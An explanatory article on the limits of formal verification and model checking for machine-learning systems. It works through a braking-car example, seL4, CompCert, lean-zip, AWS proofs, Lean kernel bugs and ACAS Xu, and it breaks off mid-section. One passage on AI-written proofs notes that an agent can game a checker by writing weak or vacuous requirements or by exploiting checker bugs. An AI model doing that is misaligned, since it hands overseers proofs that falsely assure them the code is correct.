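# Limits of formal verification and model checking for systems that contain machine learning

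## What it means to verify a system with a learned part

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis to show that a model of a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers have applied it for decades to computer chips, compilers and flight software, where people wrote out every step the machine takes. Many newer systems contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. This is usually a neural network, such as one that detects obstacles in images from a car's camera.

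There is still fairly little research that combines formal methods and machine learning. In their February 2026 review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for empirical studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and kept 46 of 916 results. The remaining gaps they list include scaling to large models and limited real-world validation.

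### System, environment and property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) defines the verification problem with three inputs: a model *S* of the system, a model *E* of its environment, and a property Φ. A verifier determines whether *S* always has the property Φ when running in *E*, and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, the verifier typically supplies a counterexample, which is an execution in which Φ fails. Some tools also supply a certificate of correctness when the answer is yes.

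Both *S* and *E* are models that someone has to build, and *E* is often harder to build. Seshia and colleagues point out that the boundary between system and environment is clear for a device driver, and that it is usually acceptable to let the environment do anything within a few constraints. In rush-hour traffic, the modeller may not even be able to list the variables that matter. If the model lets the environment do anything at all, the verifier returns many counterexamples that could never happen on a real road. Păsăreanu (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, identifies the same problem of changing conditions that are hard to measure, as well as the size of the networks.

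### A car that brakes by itself

The automatic emergency braking system in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) is an example of this scheme. A camera takes a picture of the road ahead, and a neural network, the learned component, classifies the picture as containing an obstacle or not. A hand-written software controller combines that output with the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle and sets the brakes. The vehicle then slows according to its mass, tyres and brakes. Braking changes where the car is and so changes the next picture, which engineers call a closed loop. The camera, network, controller and vehicle make up *S*, and the road, including other cars, pedestrians, weather and light, is *E*.

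The property Φ in this example is that the distance to an obstacle always stays above 5 metres. Φ does not refer to pictures or to the network.

Even a property this short needs explicit assumptions about the environment. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that slows by 8 metres per second each second needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If *E* allows an obstacle to appear suddenly 20 metres ahead, Φ is false whatever network the car uses. Whoever poses the problem therefore has to specify which starting situations and road events count, and a "yes" applies only to those.

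Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write out this kind of question in full. Let *x* be the state of the system, here distance and speed. In one time step of length δ the state moves to

*x* + (*F*(*x*) + *B*·*u*(*x*) + ε)·δ

where *F* describes the physics, *u*(*x*) is the output of the network, *B* is a fixed matrix for how that output acts on the state, and ε is any disturbance from a permitted set. The avoid half of their definition of safety requires that no permitted starting state and no permitted disturbance ever lead into an unsafe state, at any step up to a chosen horizon. (The other half requires the system to reach a goal.) For the car the unsafe states are those with a distance of 5 metres or less. One thing hides in the notation. A camera network takes a picture as input, so to write *u*(*x*) at all, someone must first supply a function from distance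 and speed to pictures.

### Testing, theorem proving and model checking

The main methods differ in the set of cases over which they can show that a property always holds. SWEBOK, the software profession's guide to its body of knowledge, defines testing as checking a program's behaviour on a finite set of cases selected from a usually infinite set of possible executions. Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that none remain. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recalls that he allowed an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, because a tester can try every input.

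The time needed to test every possible input grows quickly with the size of the input. A circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, which would take about seven months to test at a billion per second. A colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels, the size Dreossi and colleagues use as an example, has 256^(1000×600×3) possible values, a number with more than four million digits.

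No finite list of tests can cover every value of a continuous quantity. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small steering networks in a driving simulator and rendered the same stretch of road from the same camera positions in clear weather, in fog, at night and in low sun. They then blended each clear image with its disturbed counterpart, at a strength that varies continuously from 0 (clear) to 1 (the full disturbance). A test drive samples only individual strengths. A formal method called bound propagation uses the network's weights to compute a range that contains the steering output at every strength. One network looked acceptable in the rendered conditions, but its worst case lay at an intermediate strength.

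The calculation took minutes on one graphics processor for 133 camera positions. Checking ten strengths at each position frame by frame would take only 1,330 images, but it would leave the strengths between those ten untested. Covering every whole lap in which the strength varies independently from one position to the next would take 10¹³³ combinations, so comparing the method with that figure slightly overstates its advantage. All the evidence comes from simulation, and Ghalan and colleagues call their evidence of failures between test cases preliminary.

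Theorem proving is verification by a logical proof, which people usually write with software or AI help and a program then checks. It ranges over all values of the variables at once, because the argument manipulates symbols and never lists cases. For the braking car the core of such a proof fits in a few lines. Write *d* for the distance, *v* for the speed and *b* for the deceleration under full braking, and consider the condition

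*d* − *v*²/(2*b*) > 5

which states that the car could still stop with more than 5 metres to spare. While the car brakes fully towards a stationary obstacle, *d* shrinks at rate *v*, and the stopping distance *v*²/(2*b*) shrinks at rate *v* too. The left-hand side stays constant, so if the condition holds when braking begins, it holds until the car stands still. This covers every speed and every distance. What it leaves open is whether braking begins in time, and that depends on the network.

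Proofs of this type can also cover unlimited time, which no test drive can. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used a theorem prover for systems that mix software with physics. They proved that their model of a highway car in a single lane never collides, however long the trip, with reaction time and brake force allowed to vary. The case study they worked from came with a written specification, a simulator and a neural controller. They found inconsistencies between the specification and the simulator, and after trying to repair these they still found numerous counterexamples. The theorem about the model therefore did not guarantee how the simulated car would behave. Any proof also rests on a trusted base, which is everything it relies on without proving.

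Model checking verifies a system by automatically exploring every reachable state of a model of it. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, in their *Turing Lecture*, describe it as an algorithm that determines whether an abstract model satisfies a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "at every future moment, the distance exceeds 5 metres". If the formula fails, the algorithm produces an execution that violates it. An engineer might model the braking car by rounding distance to whole metres from 0 to 100 and speed to whole metres per second from 0 to 40. That gives 101 × 41 = 4,141 states, which a laptop can explore in an instant. Each additional variable multiplies the number of states, and this growth is called state explosion.

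Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, stress that when a user simplifies a system so that a model checker can handle it, the guarantee holds for the simplified model but does not automatically hold for the original. They also describe building a model that is both faithful to the original and efficient to check as a difficult task.

### What a trained network is

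A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) build it from layers. A layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *A*, adds a list of constants *b*, and applies a simple function to each result. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Some layers, typically the last, omit the function. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. For the braking car, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel, and the last holds a score for each possible answer.

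Training sets the numbers in *A* and *b* by adjusting them until the outputs on a large set of examples come close to the desired ones. When training stops, the numbers no longer change, and the network is a fixed function that a verifier can work on. Seshia and colleagues warn that some systems keep learning in use, in which case verification has to allow for future changes or run again as they occur. A retrained network is a different function, so a proof about the old network does not automatically apply to it.

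In principle, then, nothing about a trained network is hidden, since anyone with the weights can compute every output. The difficulty is that the weights do not read as rules. Bollig shows this with two tiny networks of identical structure: two inputs, three ReLU units, one output. In one of them the weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and it computes

max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0) + max(*x*₂, 0) − max(−*x*₂, 0)

which a little algebra turns into the larger of *x*₁ and *x*₂. The other has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and what it computes is much less clear. Bollig gives three sample values: it returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93).

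For the inputs −5 and −2, the network returns 0.07 instead of the maximum, −2, because all three units return zero and only the final constant is left. A tester might well miss this by stopping after the earlier samples, where the output is close to the maximum. This network has 13 adjustable numbers. The image classifiers in the braking example include AlexNet, which has about 60 million, and no single one of them stands for "pedestrian" or "brake light". An engineer reviewing hand-written code can find the line that handles pedestrians and check it, but a trained network has no such line.

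### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that returns "don't know" to every question is sound. Adding completeness takes much more computation.

Bollig's maximum network shows how a tool can be sound and incomplete. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The property holds, since the larger of the two inputs is at most 1. A simple tool might calculate a range for each unit separately. The unit for *x*₁ − *x*₂ then ranges from 0 to 1, the unit for *x*₂ ranges from 0 to 1, and the unit for −*x*₂ is always 0. Adding the ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which is correct but too high to confirm the property. The first two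 units can't both reach 1 at once, because the first does so only when *x*₂ is 0 and the second only when *x*₂ is 1, but the tool misses this by treating them separately. Urban and Miné call this failure to verify a correct program a false alarm.

Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide, for every program, whether it is correct. Urban and Miné conclude that a tool has to give up full automation, restrict the programs it handles, or accept incompleteness. Interactive theorem proving gives up full automation, model checking of finite models restricts the programs, and many tools that analyse source code directly accept incompleteness. A fixed ReLU network is a restricted kind of program, and Bollig proves that an algorithm can in principle decide whether it has any given property expressible in linear arithmetic. The proof does not guarantee that the algorithm will finish in a practical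 amount of time.

Soundness can also depend on idealised assumptions. Bollig's networks compute with exact real numbers, whereas a chip in a car rounds after nearly every operation. Urban and Miné list reasoning about exact numbers among the idealisations under which a tool may be sound only in theory, and they ask toolmakers to state such limits openly.

### Three claims about the limits

How much verification can do for the braking car depends on three claims. First, a proof covers only what somebody stated and modelled, so it does not reveal errors in Φ, in the model of the road or in the model of the camera. Second, exhaustive search may work for a rounded-off car with 4,141 states or for a small network on its own, but it fails for the whole system of camera, network, controller, vehicle and road. Third, when engineers cannot check everything and pick the inputs and situations that look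 most dangerous, they can miss couplings, which are failures that arise only when several conditions combine. For example, the car might pass with low sun, a wet road or a pedestrian half hidden by a van, but fail when all three occur together.

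## What a machine-checked proof covers and what it leaves out

A machine-checked theorem about a system is an implication:

if the assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₙ hold, then the model *M* has the property *P*.

The proof checker confirms that *P* follows from the assumptions and *M*. It does not check whether the assumptions are true of the real machine, whether *M* describes that machine, or whether *P* is what its users need. In the short proof about the braking car, the assumptions are that the obstacle stands still, that the car brakes at the full rate *b*, and that the stopping condition holds when braking begins. *M* consists of the equations for distance and speed, and *P* is the claim that the distance stays above 5 metres.

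A proof of *P* has to rule out every way in which *P* can fail, including those that nobody thought of. The algebra for the braking car did this for every speed and distance at once. Somebody still has to write down *P*, and people sometimes dismiss theorem proving because it checks only what somebody designed in, but that objection applies only to the choice of *P*.

### Bugs that the seL4 proof exposed

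The verification of seL4 shows roughly how many unforeseen failures a proof can expose. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls how all other programs use a computer's memory and processor. Klein et al. (2009) wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does, a more detailed executable specification of how it does it, and 8,700 lines of C code. They then used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to show that each layer refines the one above it.

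Refinement here requires a relation *R* that links states of the C program to states of the specification. If *R* links *s* to σ and the C program can step from *s* to *s*′, the specification must permit a step from σ to some σ′ that *R* links to *s*′. If this holds for every step, no run of the kernel, however long, can depart from the specification. The model treats user programs as steps that can change any memory they can access in any way, so the proof covers buggy and malicious programs without a list of attacks.

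Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. Typical examples were missing checks on user input and side effects in the middle of an operation. Work on the C code then exposed 144 more defects. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one, a line of C compared the interrupt controller's result with zero, although the controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active. Many of these defects could have crashed the kernel or created a security vulnerability.

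Before the C verification started in earnest, people had found only 16 defects in the C code. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (Zhao, 2015) describes these as bugs found in testing, but according to Klein, people found them while using the kernel in student projects and porting it to another processor. A dedicated test campaign might have found more, so comparing these 16 defects with the 144 found during verification is not a fair comparison of testing and proof. Still, this case shows that a proof can expose well over a hundred faults that nobody had listed beforehand.

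The seL4 project reports that more than 15 years of tests and use have revealed no functional correctness defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, the project found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel.

### A missing requirement

A proof of *P* does not show whether *P* omits a requirement. A car that never drives satisfies the 5-metre property. So does a car that brakes so hard for a shadow that the car behind hits it, because the property concerns only the obstacle ahead.

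The lean-zip library is a recent version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original data. This theorem is not a complete specification, because two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The proofs also cover the compression format and the checksum.

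*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt by the blogger kirancodes to break lean-zip in April 2026. An AI agent, Claude, ran fuzzing tools, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and check for crashes. The blogger had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not see signs that the code was proved correct and give up early. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times.

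They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a bug in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which no theorems had been proved. An archive file's header gives the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. A tiny file with an enormous declared size could therefore crash the program. The standard unzip tool makes this check. The other bug was in the Lean runtime, which is part of the trusted base because it is the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

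Even 105 million runs are a finite sample, and fuzzers of this type mostly detect crashes and memory errors. They would probably miss an error that made lean-zip decompress a file to the wrong text. The experiment is good evidence that the verified code handles memory safely, but weaker evidence about the other properties the theorems cover.

### A wrong or vacuous requirement

A written requirement can also be wrong. Amazon Web Services (AWS) maintains aws-c-common, a library of basic C code, together with 169 small proofs that run whenever a developer changes it. Each proof states what a function may assume and what must hold after it has run. A bounded model checker then searches every execution up to a set size for one that meets the assumptions but violates the conclusion. In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe spending a year moving these proofs, which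 cover more than 20,000 lines of code, to other tools. They found several errors in the specifications.

One specification described when a block of text in memory counts as well formed. It allowed a block to have no memory allocated if its current length was zero, when it should have required its capacity to be zero. The error had been there for at least two years. Unit tests could not catch it, because every correct block also satisfied the weaker rule. The researchers found it when they changed their model so that a request for memory could fail, as it can on a real computer. Their report led AWS to review all its proofs of this type, which uncovered many other issues that were then fixed.

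In another proof, a check that was supposed to confirm that a multiplication had overflowed (produced a result too large to store) mistakenly tested whether an addition would overflow. To save computing time, one of the two numbers had been restricted to either zero or the largest possible value, and the wrong check happens to give the right answer for both. When Priya and colleagues removed the restriction, their tool produced a counterexample.

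A third error made a check vacuous. The writer had joined two conditions with "and" instead of "or", with an effect like this:

if *a* < *b* − 5 and *a* ≥ *b* + 5, then check the property.

No ordinary numbers *a* and *b* meet both conditions, so the check never ran, and the proof would have succeeded whatever the code did. Contradictory assumptions have the same effect on a whole theorem, because every *P* follows from *A*₁ to *A*ₙ if they cannot all hold at once. Priya and colleagues found the error with vacuity detection, which tests whether any execution reaches each check. The original tool's coverage report had already shown that the line never ran, but apparently nobody had acted on it.

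Because of these errors, some of the proofs gave less assurance for years than their readers would have assumed. The library itself was not necessarily faulty. Priya and colleagues report no new bugs in it, apart from one function, described in an appendix, whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. They do not know whether that function causes trouble in practice, or how many specification errors remain.

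### A model that differs from the system

The original proofs missed the undefined function because the tool had never analysed it. When AWS compiles the library for verification, the build replaces some functions with versions that suit the model checker. It also replaces the multiplication function with a command built into the model checker, so even the corrected proof does not check any code that a customer runs.

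Deliberately simplified stand-ins create the same problem. To keep the analysis small, AWS used a stub, a short piece of code that imitates a function, in place of the function that deletes an entry from a table. The stub deleted the entry but did not reduce the count of entries. The proof was valid for the stub, but when Priya and colleagues put the real function back, the count became negative in some executions, which exposed an error in the assumptions about the table's initial state.

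Some certification schemes also leave a gap between the model and the code. Zhao notes that the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, mandates formal methods for the requirements, the functional specification and the high-level design. But evaluators usually confirm only informally that the program matches its low-level design.

The seL4 proof reaches the C code, and on some processors the binary code that the chip executes. It still depends on a list of assumptions, which the project publishes in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Several of them concern the model:

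- Memory: apart from the processor and its memory-management unit, no device writes directly to memory, or any device that does so behaves properly. Otherwise a faulty disk controller could overwrite the kernel.
- Starting state: the kernel has loaded correctly. This leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code.
- Leaks of information: the model contains every channel through which a secret could pass from one program to another.

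The project's engineers know that the assumption about leaks is false. The model leaves out timing, and a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The theorem that secrets do not leak is therefore valid only for the channels in the model. The engineers also acknowledge a weakness in their treatment of virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's data. They proved a set of conditions under which their simple picture of the kernel's own memory is accurate, but no machine check ensured that the set was complete.

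A published list of assumptions leaves a reviewer much less to check. A reviewer who accepts the proof can concentrate on about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, the start-up code and a few statements about hardware. Without the proof, the reviewer would have to search the whole kernel for every kind of fault. The braking car has no comparably short list of assumptions about the road.

### A fault in the trusted base

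The fuzzing of lean-zip also exposed a memory bug in the Lean runtime. For certain extreme requests, the runtime miscalculated how much memory to reserve and then wrote past the end of the reserved memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when kirancodes published the post. No theorem about lean-zip could have ruled out the bug, because every such theorem assumes that the runtime works.

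*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) systematically lists such dependencies for CompCert, which translates C into machine-level code. CompCert's theorem states that the output behaves as the source does if the compiler finishes successfully and the source program never does anything that the C standard leaves undefined. Even so, CompCert has had bugs, and some could produce wrong code without warning.

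CompCert's trusted base includes the kernel of the proof assistant Coq, the small program that checks each proof. Coq has had about one critical bug a year on average. Most of CompCert is written in Coq, and a tool called an extractor translates it into the programming language OCaml. The trusted base therefore also includes the extractor, the OCaml compiler and some hand-written OCaml code. The descriptions of C and of the target processor are part of it too.

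Monniaux and Boulmé use a very small program to show how running code can contradict a proof about it. In Coq, as in mathematics, a function called twice with the same input returns the same value, so it is easy to prove that the two results are equal. But the user may connect that function to OCaml code that adds one to a counter at each call and returns the new value. The running program then compares 1 with 2 and returns "false", even though Coq accepted a proof that the result is "true".

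Kirancodes recalls that Yang and colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs in 2011 and found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. The seL4 project quotes the same study's finding that, after about six processor-years of testing, a development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which the researchers could not find wrong-code errors. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that a bug in Coq has let an error into CompCert, because CompCert's designers would have had to trigger the bug by accident, in a way that no reader noticed and no test revealed.

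That reasoning depends on the proof's author being honest, and two Lean faults in the summer of 2026 show what can happen when someone tries to fool the checker. On 25 July a repository appeared with a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) traces the fault to the kernel, which failed to reject certain badly formed definitions. Anyone who exploited it could prove any statement, including 0 = 1, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof would show nothing wrong. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the false disproof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, submitted a repair on 28 July, the day of the report, and it reached the nightly test builds a day later. Brossard advised organisations with security-critical proofs to recheck them on the repaired kernel.

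*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the September fault, which was outside Lean's kernel. Lean has a mathematical definition of how to cut a piece out of a text, and fast compiled code for the same job. The two gave different results for one extreme input, and Trail of Bits used that contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The Lean team merged a fix for the related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch within five days.

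Trail of Bits does not report whether independent checkers accepted the proof, but their verdict would have been little evidence either way. A proof that relies on compiled code adds that code's result as an axiom, and checkers accept axioms without proof. Lean lists a proof's axioms on request, so a careful reader could have spotted the extra one.

The Lean project's main defence against kernel bugs is to have several independent checkers. In a June 2026 talk, Lean developers argued that disagreement between checkers exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But in July the official kernel and Nanoda made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to expose it. Reading the axiom list would have helped with the September proof but not the July one. Both invalid proofs concerned famous problems, so people had a reason to doubt them at once. An invalid proof about an archive parser would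 attract much less suspicion.

### Fetzer's objection

Faults in the model and the trusted base both arise because a proof is about mathematical objects, while a running program is a physical process. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer concluded that no method can guarantee how programs perform with complete reliability, even in theory. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures open to proof, from programs, which he regarded as causal models of those structures. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) summarises the central point, which is that a program sits in the memory of a real computer, so its behaviour is an empirical question.

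Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists (1989) replied angrily in the same journal with a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*, saying that Fetzer was attacking a straw man. They argued that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that many technical papers had carefully set out the limits of proof. They also pointed to existing work applying formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware.

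Fetzer replied that publications by Hoare and Dijkstra did contain the idea of absolute verification, if not the phrase. He then narrowed the dispute by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to causal systems, from relative verification, which does apply to them but depends on assumptions about the world and is not conclusive. He also raised the case of missiles that reprogram themselves in flight, where a proof would have to be updated as the program changed. A system that continues to learn while in use poses the same difficulty.

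Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and every program on every machine meets a specification equivalent to "true", so verification of real programs is at least sometimes possible. The refutation works logically, but it does not resolve Fetzer's worry, because a specification that any behaviour satisfies has no practical use.

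Paulson's answer is more useful to an engineer. He agrees that every assumption needs attention, but he doesn't think each one needs a proof. For example, people who verify a security design usually assume that the encryption is unbreakable, and they have to justify that by other means. The seL4 project also accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, since a cosmic ray can change a memory cell and make a system violate any property proved about it.

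Fetzer was right that a theorem cannot guarantee what a machine will do, but the theorem still has value, as his critics argued. In seL4 and CompCert, the faults found later were almost entirely in parts that had been assumed correct rather than proved. Narrowing down where faults occur is a large practical gain, and it lets engineers direct their tests at those parts.

### What people still have to check when AI writes the proofs

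The main practical objection to this kind of verification has long been the effort it takes. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Adding one feature changed less than 5 per cent of the code but required about a person-year of new proof work, because it broke properties that other proofs relied on.

AI may remove much of this effort. The Lean developers' talk gives lean-zip as one example. Another is the work of Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, on Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. With help from Claude models, he produced 39,000 lines of Lean about the part of Move that checks for unsafe uses of memory. This took 27 working days. Without AI it would have taken an estimated five to six months, or four to five times as long, though this comparison comes from people who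 promote Lean. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, one of which took him two days.

The case for AI-written proofs is strong because nobody has to trust the AI. If the checker is sound, it does not matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, or whether anyone can follow it. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's full formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. To understand what it establishes, a reader needs the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms.

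For software, the statement being proved can be long. The abstract specification of seL4 has about 4,900 lines. Klein's team conceded that a proof shows only that the program has the same bugs as its specification, but argued that the specification is simpler and easier to reason about than the C code, and that the proof removes whole classes of bugs. The project still tests verified code, partly to check whether the specification describes what the developers intended.

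People therefore still have to read specifications when proofs are easy to produce, and that work may become harder. A weak or vacuous requirement is easier to prove than a strong one, and an AI agent whose task is to get a proof accepted can choose the weak one if it also writes the requirement. The agent may also find a bug in the checker. De Moura said after the July fault that such cases would keep happening, because AI systems are very good at exploiting them. If so, Monniaux and Boulmé's reassurance about accidental errors does not apply to proofs that an AI system finds by searching for whatever the checker accepts.

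Some of the remaining checks are easy to automate. A tool can list the source files that have no theorems, which would have included lean-zip's archive parser, and it can test whether any execution reaches each check. Priya and colleagues found one error because a programming editor warned that a specification mixed up two kinds of text. Deciding whether a requirement is the right one still takes a person who knows what the system is for. Such a person can judge the car's 5-metre property in a minute. There is no statement to judge yet for the network that classifies pictures, because nobody has defined an obstacle in terms of pixels.

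## Why learned behaviour is hard to specify

Engineers often train a component because they don't know how to program it. A short argument connects this to the limits of verification:

1. Engineers train a component when nobody can write its task down as rules.
2. A full specification of the task would consist of such rules.
3. So nobody can write the full specification, and whatever a verifier proves about the component is a surrogate property, one that people can write down and check in place of the intended one.

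This argument is roughly right for a network that classifies pictures. It is less accurate in other cases because both premises have exceptions, and because engineers also prove surrogate properties when the intended property is easy to state.

### A task that engineers could write down

People sometimes train a network for a task they have already written down, as with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move, assigned penalties to near-collisions and unnecessary alerts, and computed the advice with the lowest expected penalty for each point on a grid of situations. The table took up about 2 gigabytes, more than many aircraft computers have available, so researchers trained 45 small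 networks to approximate it in about 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

The table is almost a full specification, since one could require each network to give the same advice. But the table covers only grid points, and networks this small won't match it everywhere. Some of the differences may be harmless.

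Every network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction in which it lies, its relative heading, and the two speeds. An engineer knows what each number means and can write requirements about it. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published ten. For example, the network should advise a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, and "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. Another of the ten concerns an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the aircraft. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" for any input that meets all of these conditions:

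- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the intruder lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly head-on
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

A pilot would recognise any violation of the property as a mistake. But at the speeds it covers, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, and a turn can hardly help by then. The property rules out only one absurd answer in a small region, and it accepts any turn, including one in the wrong direction.

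The intended property, that the aircraft never collide, is also easy to write. In their report on formal specifications, Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, give its general form in temporal logic:

□ dist(*vehicle*, *obstacle*) ≥ *d*ₘᵢₙ

where □ means "at all future times". To prove this, someone needs a model of both aircraft in flight as well as the network, whereas the ten properties of Katz and colleagues concern the network alone. In this case engineers have words for what they want, and the surrogate is simply much cheaper to check.

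### A pedestrian in a picture

"There is a pedestrian in this image" is hard to specify formally. A person can easily judge whether a picture shows a pedestrian, but nobody has written down a condition on pixel values that holds exactly when it does. Such a condition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so engineers could use it instead of the network.

A specification does not always have to solve the task in this way. "The output contains the same numbers in ascending order" specifies sorting without describing how to sort, and the car's 5-metre property does not describe how to brake. The premise that a full specification would consist of the missing rules holds mainly for recognition tasks, where the specification has to describe the answer itself.

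An engineer can instead write the requirement about the street: whenever a pedestrian stands within 40 metres of the camera, the network outputs "obstacle". That is clear enough for most purposes, although somebody still has to decide whether a child in a pushchair or a reflection in a shop window counts as a pedestrian. But the network receives only pictures, so the requirement still depends on a function from streets to pictures.

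Requirements for whole vehicles are harder to specify than those for ACAS Xu, but easier than those for recognising a pedestrian. They often start as laws written for people, and Sogokon and colleagues describe several attempts to make such laws precise. Researchers at Mobileye interpreted drivers' duty of "reasonable care" as five rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, and turned these into formulas about safe distances. Critics have pointed out that the rules keep the car from causing accidents but don't ensure that it avoids them altogether. A German traffic rule forbids drivers from endangering the traffic behind when they move left to overtake, and the team that formalised it had to decide what "endangered" means.

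Webster and colleagues checked a model of an unmanned aircraft against the Rules of the Air. They formalised three passages of the document, which has about 15,000 words. Some aviation requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill can do, and Sogokon and colleagues think these cannot yet be formalised.

### A late-braking car that passes its checks

At 20 metres per second, the braking car needs 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking more than 30 metres from a pedestrian to stay more than 5 metres away. If its network first recognises a pedestrian standing in the road at 28 metres, the car stops 3 metres short and violates Φ. Several common surrogate properties would not reveal this.

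Local robustness means that the network's answer *N*(*x*) stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given input. For a picture *x*₀ and a tolerance ε, it requires that

*N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀) for every *x* in which no pixel value differs from *x*₀ by more than ε.

Local robustness means that a network gives the same answer to a picture and to nearly identical pictures. It doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a network that always answers "no obstacle" is robust. A verifier could prove robustness for pictures taken 40, 35 and 31 metres from an obstacle, where the network answers "no obstacle", and at 27 and 20 metres, where it answers "obstacle", even though the car brakes too late.

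In practice, engineers can start from pictures that a person has labelled and also require the correct answer. Labels on the pictures at 35 and 31 metres would expose this particular fault, but the proof would extend the result only to pictures that look almost the same. If a pedestrian takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change by large amounts, so the new picture falls outside the tolerance. Local robustness is still attractive because engineers do not have to define a pedestrian. They only have to assume that tiny changes in brightness do not create or remove one.

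Monotonicity requires an output to move in one direction as an input grows. It suits networks whose inputs have a meaning. Imagine a version of the car in which a radar supplies the distance *d*, and a network turns *d* and the speed *v* into a braking force *u*(*d*, *v*). The car should never brake less because an obstacle is closer:

*u*(*d*₁, *v*) ≥ *u*(*d*₂, *v*) whenever *d*₁ ≤ *d*₂.

A monotonicity requirement specifies the direction of a network's response, but not how much or how early it should brake. A network that brakes fully below 28 metres and not at all above that distance satisfies this requirement at every speed. Monotonicity is mostly useless for a camera network, because a brighter pixel is no more evidence of a pedestrian than a darker one.

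An input-output range requires every input in one region to produce an output in another. The ACAS Xu property for a head-on intruder is one example. For the radar car, an engineer might require full braking whenever the distance is below 25 metres and the speed is above 10 metres per second. The late-braking network passes this check too, because its error lies just outside the chosen region. An engineer who had calculated the stopping distance would set the limit at 31 metres and catch the error. This surrogate therefore depends on the engineer knowing where the danger lies, and it too needs interpretable inputs.

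The fourth surrogate uses a generative model *G*, which draws a picture from a list *z* of facts about the scene, such as the pedestrian's position and the light. The property is

*N*(*G*(*z*)) = "obstacle" for every *z* with a pedestrian nearer than 40 metres.

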